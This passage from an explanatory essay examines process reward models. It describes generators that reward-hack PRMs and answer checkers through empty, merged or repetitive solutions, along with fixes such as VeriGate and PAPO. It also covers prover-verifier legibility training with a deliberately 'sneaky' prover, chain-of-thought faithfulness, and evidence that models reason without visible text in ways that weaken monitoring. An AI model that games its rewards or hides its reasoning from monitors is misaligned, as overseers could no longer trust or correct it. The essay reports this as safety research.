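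But the generator still learned to game the PRM, at training step 270 instead of step 25. Scoring a solution by its minimum step score removes the incentive to pad it, but leaves an incentive to write very little, because each added step is another chance of a low score. All the collapses in the unsupervised PRM experiments occurred with the minimum, and those generators also learned to write less.

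Models can also exploit the definition of a step. The PRM treated a double line break as the end of a step. One version of the training formula put solutions with more steps at a disadvantage, so the generator stopped using line breaks and wrote everything as a single step. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by comparing rewards per token instead of per step.

### Bringing back the answer key

The other fixes base part of the reward on known correct answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and added a reward for matching them. Combined with the minimum, this produced stable training and the best average score, 53.3%.

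The improvement is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with the answer key alone. Combining the rewards also gave the best average for the other two generators, so it probably helps somewhat.

Adding answer checks doesn't reliably prevent gaming. The unsupervised PRM experiments included runs with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. In those runs, all three generators still collapsed under the PRM trained on human labels, and the smallest collapsed sooner than it had without the checks.

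Generators can exploit the answer checker too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the generator had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer, so the checker marked them correct. They tried giving these solutions no reward, but the generator learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

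*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the PRM's influence more strictly. If some sampled solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, training uses only the answer key. The PRM is used only when every sampled solution is wrong, since GRPO then has no differences to learn from. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter generator got every sample wrong on 41.7% of MATH problems. The paper reports that average accuracy rose by about 12% for this generator and 20% for a smaller one, with less reward hacking than when PRM scores replace the answer key. Gan and colleagues restricted step scores in the same way when their best reward model outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning.

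Under this rule, a PRM can't override a correct answer, but it has full control on the hardest problems, where it is least reliable. In Agrawal and colleagues' own comparison, PRM scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder datasets. VeriGate also adds up later step scores, the method that quickly failed for Cheng and colleagues, so its stability probably comes from the restriction.

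The VeriGate paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect less gaming. If a trick raises the scores of all sampled solutions to a problem by the same amount, VeriGate's comparison within the group cancels the increase. But a trick that appears in only some of the samples still gives those samples an advantage. Ordinary GRPO also cancels a uniform increase, and Tiwari and colleagues' generator still gamed both PRMs under GRPO.

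PAPO normalizes the two kinds of reward separately. It first compares all the solutions to a problem by whether their answers are right. It then compares only the correct ones by the judge's grade for their reasoning, and adds the two results. Suppose four solutions include two with right answers, graded 1 and 0.5:

| Solution | From the answer | From the reasoning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
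| Right answer, sound reasoning | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right answer, minor flaws | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A long, wrong solution gains nothing from a high grade from the judge, so the feedback loop can't start. The judge's grades also provide a signal when every answer in a group is right, where the answer key can't separate the solutions. By the end of ordinary training with the answer key, 69% of samples were in groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, so they provided no signal.

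On olympiad problems, PAPO reached 51.3%, while training with the answer key peaked at 46.3% and then declined. Multiplying the two rewards also prevented the collapse but reached only 46.7%. According to the published formulas, multiplication and PAPO treat a group of all-correct solutions identically, so PAPO's advantage should come from groups that mix correct and incorrect solutions, where it separates sound from flawed reasoning more sharply.

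With these repairs, feedback on reasoning can improve training without an immediate collapse. But OpenAI had recommended process supervision as a way to avoid relying on outcomes, and VeriGate and PAPO rely on outcomes to keep the process reward under control. These methods offer some support for a negative alignment tax when process and outcome supervision are combined, but they need problems whose answers a computer can check.

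### Whether a better PRM would resist

Defenders of process supervision can reply that these experiments used weak PRMs. The PRMs that failed in training had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the open PRMs in these studies did not learn from large-scale human labels. OpenAI built its 2023 PRM from GPT-4, but no published experiment has trained a generator against it, so we don't know how long it would have remained reliable.

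The point about human labels is the weaker part of this reply. Cheng and colleagues' PRM and the supervised one in the unsupervised PRM experiments both learned from PRM800K, the human labels that OpenAI used. Generators gamed both PRMs, so the labels alone are evidently not enough to prevent gaming.

The size of the PRM may matter more. Tiwari and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models delay this kind of failure but don't prevent it. A GPT-4-scale PRM might therefore allow a long and useful training run before gaming begins. That would help a developer who can detect the gaming in time, which is easy in mathematics with an answer key and much harder where the PRM is the only check on the work.

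A better argument for OpenAI's approach is that its labellers kept correcting the PRM. In the experiments where gaming occurred, the researchers kept the PRM fixed, so the generator needed to find only one weakness, because nobody would correct it. If people had labelled the generator's latest high-scoring outputs every few dozen steps, they would have noticed the empty replies immediately. They would also have needed a new rule for incomplete solutions.

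Cheng and colleagues likewise consider it essential to retrain the PRM along with the generator, and DeepSeek later updated its proof verifier as its proof generator improved. But besides needing the resources that DeepSeek cited, retraining was unstable in OpenAI's small-scale experiments, for reasons the team couldn't identify.

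## Whether the supervised reasoning is readable and reflects how the model works

Lightman and colleagues predicted that process supervision would make reasoning more "interpretable". They could have meant that the steps would be correct, that a reader could easily check them (legibility), or that they would reflect how the model actually reached its answer (faithfulness).

The marble problem, whose answer is 7, shows how these can come apart. A mathematician could solve it by reading off the coefficient of x² in

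(1 + x)³ × (1 + x + x² + x³)

Each factor of 1 + x stands for a marble that Tom takes or leaves, and the last factor stands for taking between zero and three yellow ones. The coefficient is 7, so the solution is correct, but few schoolchildren could check it. Adding the four colours to the three yellow marbles also gives 7 and is easy to follow, but the reasoning is wrong. A model that remembered the answer could write a clear and correct textbook derivation that it hadn't used to get the 7.

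Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind argued that feedback on steps makes systems easier to understand. The evidence they offered from their own experiments was trace error, which measures only whether the reasoning is correct.

OpenAI measured neither legibility nor faithfulness in 2023. Its PRM and ORM chose from the same pool of solutions, and a computer graded only the final answers. Before the main experiment, the team had sampled solutions to MATH training problems, kept the ones with correct answers, and briefly trained the generator on them so that software could separate the steps. This training, rather than the step labels, produced the format of one step per line, so the ORM's choices had the same format as the PRM's.

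The PRM might still have picked clearer solutions, since OpenAI's labellers rejected steps that they couldn't check quickly. To find out, the team would have had to compare how quickly and accurately people could check both sets of choices. Faithfulness is a harder problem, because a PRM scores only the text. If one generator uses the written steps to reach its answer and another recalls the answer and writes the same steps, the PRM gives both solutions the same score.

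Uesato and colleagues also pointed out a drawback of relying on human understanding. A computer can improve a chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but feedback on each design decision would require people with detailed knowledge of chip design. For process supervision to compete in such fields, people would have to understand them better, perhaps with the help of AI.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

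OpenAI tested legibility directly a year later. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

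The team then tried training the generator to convince a much smaller model, the verifier. They had an answer key but no step labels. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original generator and from earlier rounds.
2. The generator practised two roles by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect ones that did.

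The next verifier was trained anew on a mixture that included the new solutions, so it could learn from mistakes the previous verifier had missed.

Kirchner and colleagues defined the goal with two conditions. Completeness means the helpful generator always writes a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a generator of the same kind could write. They proved that both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the generator gives its best response. The proof assumes the generator can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, an assumption that real language models meet only approximately.

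In the version that worked best, the team took the verifier's scores for several solutions to one problem and subtracted the average. Here is how the rule would treat four solutions in the helpful role, with made-up scores:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and convincing | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Incorrect but convincing | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 1 | −1 | −1 |
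| Incorrect and unconvincing | 0 | −2 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing gets no more reward than a wrong one. This pushes the generator toward solutions that a weaker model can check, but it weakens the incentive to be correct. When the team tried a reward that put correctness first, training went worse. They suspected that the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

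### What people could check in 45 seconds

The team recruited 75 human judges to test whether solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people. Each judge had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, and the team collected 15,983 judgements. They dropped four judges who did no better than chance and excluded problems for which a generator's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The judges received no feedback on their accuracy and worked for at most four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness.

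The judges could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the original generator. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with solutions from the generator trained only for correct answers, especially on problems that this generator couldn't reliably solve, where solutions most need checking.

With the helpful generator, the judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the original generator's, and the helpful generator solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions made legible to a small model were also more legible to people.

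The sneaky generator's mistakes also became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is clear and sensible. But the evidence that people found later mistakes harder to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

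The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the generator's compute. Training was unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the generator. The team hadn't tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

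### The legibility tax

The helpful generator was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful generator and 80% for the other, a tax of about 20 percentage points.

OpenAI reported a negative tax in 2023 and a positive one in 2024, and Yura Burda, Harri Edwards and Jan Leike co-authored both papers. The results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. In 2023 OpenAI compared two ways of choosing among existing solutions, so better choices did not make the generator any worse. In 2024 it changed how the generator wrote and compared the result with training directly on the answer key, which is a more demanding baseline than an ORM.

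The 2024 experiment didn't use step labels, so it doesn't show that process supervision has a legibility tax. But it undermines the idea that the benefits in OpenAI's claim come together. When the team trained for both legibility and accuracy, there was a tradeoff between them, and a developer with an answer key and a small verifier could improve legibility without step labels.

The size of the tax is uncertain. The helpful role's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky role. The team could also have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible. They tested only one set of easy problems.

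Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax for another reason, which was that the generator had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason however it liked and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a solver for correct answers, kept it fixed, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. These are the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

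| System | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the single model is less convincing because that model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledged could be another main cause of its low score.

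They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging, but a solution with missing steps could also fit that description. When the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to argue for something false, so the reader depends on the verifier to reject the argument.

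Another drawback of separating the solver from the translator is that the explanation shows little about how the solver found its answer. The translator, a different model, writes the explanation after the solver has settled on an answer. A reader can still use it to check whether the answer is right. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's.

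### Whether the steps do the work

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind warned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. They thought this caution applied especially where a model might deceive people. They still saw a benefit in written steps, because people can give feedback on sentences but not directly on activations.

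The structure of transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, gives a reason to expect written steps to matter on hard problems. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes something down and reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. They added that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text or that it contains all the relevant reasoning.

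The argument is weakest for problems that a model can solve without writing anything down, and the range of such problems is growing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported the study itself in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

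A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down doesn't need three lines of working for a problem about cookies, and probably doesn't need written working for most of MATH either. It may still use the lines it writes. If it doesn't use them, step labels and the PRM trained on them assess only the presentation of an answer the model already had. Mang and colleagues' evidence on "miracle steps" suggests that even a small model sometimes has the answer before its working reaches it.

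One way researchers test faithfulness is to cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then see whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they insert a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such work, describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

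In another test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, to be substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. The study used only one kind of hint, on one set of questions. Still, DeepSeek trained R1 without PRMs, so process supervision is evidently not the only way to get more faithful reasoning.

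The hint test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look for arguments for an answer, and those arguments might then determine its choice. The paper's experiments used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, on fairly simple questions.

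These tests don't compare process with outcome supervision. A direct comparison would train one copy of a generator with step rewards and another with answer rewards, then interfere with the written steps of both and see which copy's answers changed more. Without that comparison, the claim that process supervision makes reasoning more faithful remains a guess.

### Whether to train written reasoning at all

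In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the model's hidden chain of thought, for example for signs that it was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that for this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It showed users a model-written summary instead of the original, and acknowledged that competitive advantage was one reason for doing so.

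In the same announcement, OpenAI said that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model human values. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to reason about safety rules without rewarding it for thoughts that complied with them, but the announcement doesn't explain.

OpenAI, which in 2023 had presented human endorsement of the reasoning as a safety benefit, now treated some forms of human approval as a threat to what the reasoning could reveal. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues explicitly applied that concern to process supervision. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations wrote it in a personal capacity. Bowen Baker, one of its senior authors, had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, as had John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who endorsed the new paper.

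Korbak and colleagues cited both the DeepMind and the OpenAI papers on process supervision, and warned that directly shaping a model's reasoning might make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. A small Google experiment supports the concern that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026) quotes the experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

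Korbak and colleagues thought that process supervision might also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and their position paper didn't recommend banning it. They wrote that a developer might reasonably accept a slight reduction in what monitors could learn if process supervision greatly improved alignment. They also warned that training on outcomes alone could make reasoning drift away from readable English, as it had in OpenAI's experiment with grade-school problems.

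Defenders of process supervision can reply that marking mathematics is different from penalising a model's stated intentions. The step 8 × 12 = 96 is part of the solution, so rewarding it helps the model reach the right answer, whereas a model may be able to do the same thing whether or not it states its intention. Korbak and colleagues used "process supervision" to cover rewards for valid steps, brevity, a certain style and the absence of offensive content, and there is little reason to expect all of these to have the same effect.

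This reply holds for an ideal PRM, whose scores depend only on mathematical correctness. Real PRMs' scores also depend on presentation, so Tiwari and colleagues' generator could raise its score partly through style. The distinction is also less clear outside mathematics, where a step may be a plan, and judging it means judging what the model intends to do.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argued that developers should go beyond what they described as current practice, protecting written reasoning from direct optimization, and train models to make their reasoning more informative. Less direct pressures can also make reasoning harder to use. When the researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its average score on AIME problems fell from 3.87 to 3.63 out of 4. An AI judge gave the score, which combines legibility with coverage,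 meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the answer recovered 23.6% of the drop in score and kept 72.5% of the reduction in length.

Protecting written reasoning may not be enough if models need it less. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported a dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 position paper, concluded with a team at OpenAI that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent (Pachocki, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). One reason is that models that predict text better can also do more without writing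 out their reasoning. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026).

None of this rules out using PRMs as OpenAI did in its 2023 tests, to choose among finished solutions. The concern about faithfulness arises when step scores train the generator, and choosing among finished solutions puts no training pressure on the generator's reasoning. OpenAI did something similar with o1, which got 83% of the 2024 AIME problems right with majority voting over 64 samples and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples, though OpenAI didn't say whether that function scored individual steps.
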